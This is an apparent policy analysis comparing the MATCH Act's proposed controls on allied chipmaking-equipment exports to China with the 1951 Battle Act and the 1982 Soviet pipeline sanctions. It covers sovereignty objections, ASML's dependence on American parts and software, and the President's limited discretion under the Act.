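| | Battle Act | Pipeline sanctions | MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would bear the penalty | Allied governments, which would lose aid | Allied companies, which would lose American goods and technology | Allied companies, which would need American licences and face penalties for violations |
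| Did allies already restrict the goods? | Mostly, through CoCom | No | Some of them |
| Warning | Terms announced in advance | None for contracts already signed | 150 or 240 days |
| Could the President hold back? | Yes, on security grounds | Yes, by lifting the controls | Only through one short extension |
| Result | The United States never cut off aid | Companies shipped, and the United States gave way | Undecided |

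Like the Battle Act, the MATCH Act is a threat that its sponsors would prefer not to carry out. Congress set the terms in both cases, and an ally could avoid the penalty by controlling its own exports. But in 1951 the United States threatened to withhold its own money, which it could do without claiming authority over British or French companies. The MATCH Act does claim authority over allies' companies, so it raises an objection about sovereignty that the Battle Act largely avoided.

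The pipeline sanctions are a closer legal parallel. They too applied American rules to European companies because those companies used American technology, and European governments objected in much the same terms. The allies can also accuse Washington of inconsistency, as they did over American grain sales in 1982. The United States still allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, case by case, while asking the Netherlands to block sales of chipmaking machines there.

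There are good reasons, however, to doubt that the dispute would end as it did in 1982. The Netherlands and Japan already restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and are arguing with Washington about how much to restrict, whereas the European governments of 1982 did not want to restrict the pipeline turbines at all. The allies would also have months to negotiate, although the servicing rules could disrupt contracts that companies signed long ago.

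American leverage is probably also greater than it was in 1982. A turbine maker could then defy Washington by delivering machines it had already built, but ASML depends on a continuing supply of parts and software, and its customers depend on its engineers for years after delivery. In the reported statements, neither the Dutch government nor the EU has threatened to order ASML to disobey, as Britain ordered John Brown to do. But China can punish European companies for obeying Washington by restricting mineral exports and acting against their operations in China, whereas the Soviet Union had little means of punishing them.

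The President would have less legal freedom than under either precedent. Under the MATCH Act, the extended controls would have to stay in place until the ally complied or, in the House version, until the law expired. Sjoerdsma's plan to ask for non-enforcement therefore depends on an administration being willing to issue the rules but not punish violations. ASML could hardly rely on that when planning its business. Under the House text, the Commerce Department would have to send ASML's chief executive a letter setting out the company's obligations and the penalties for breaching them.
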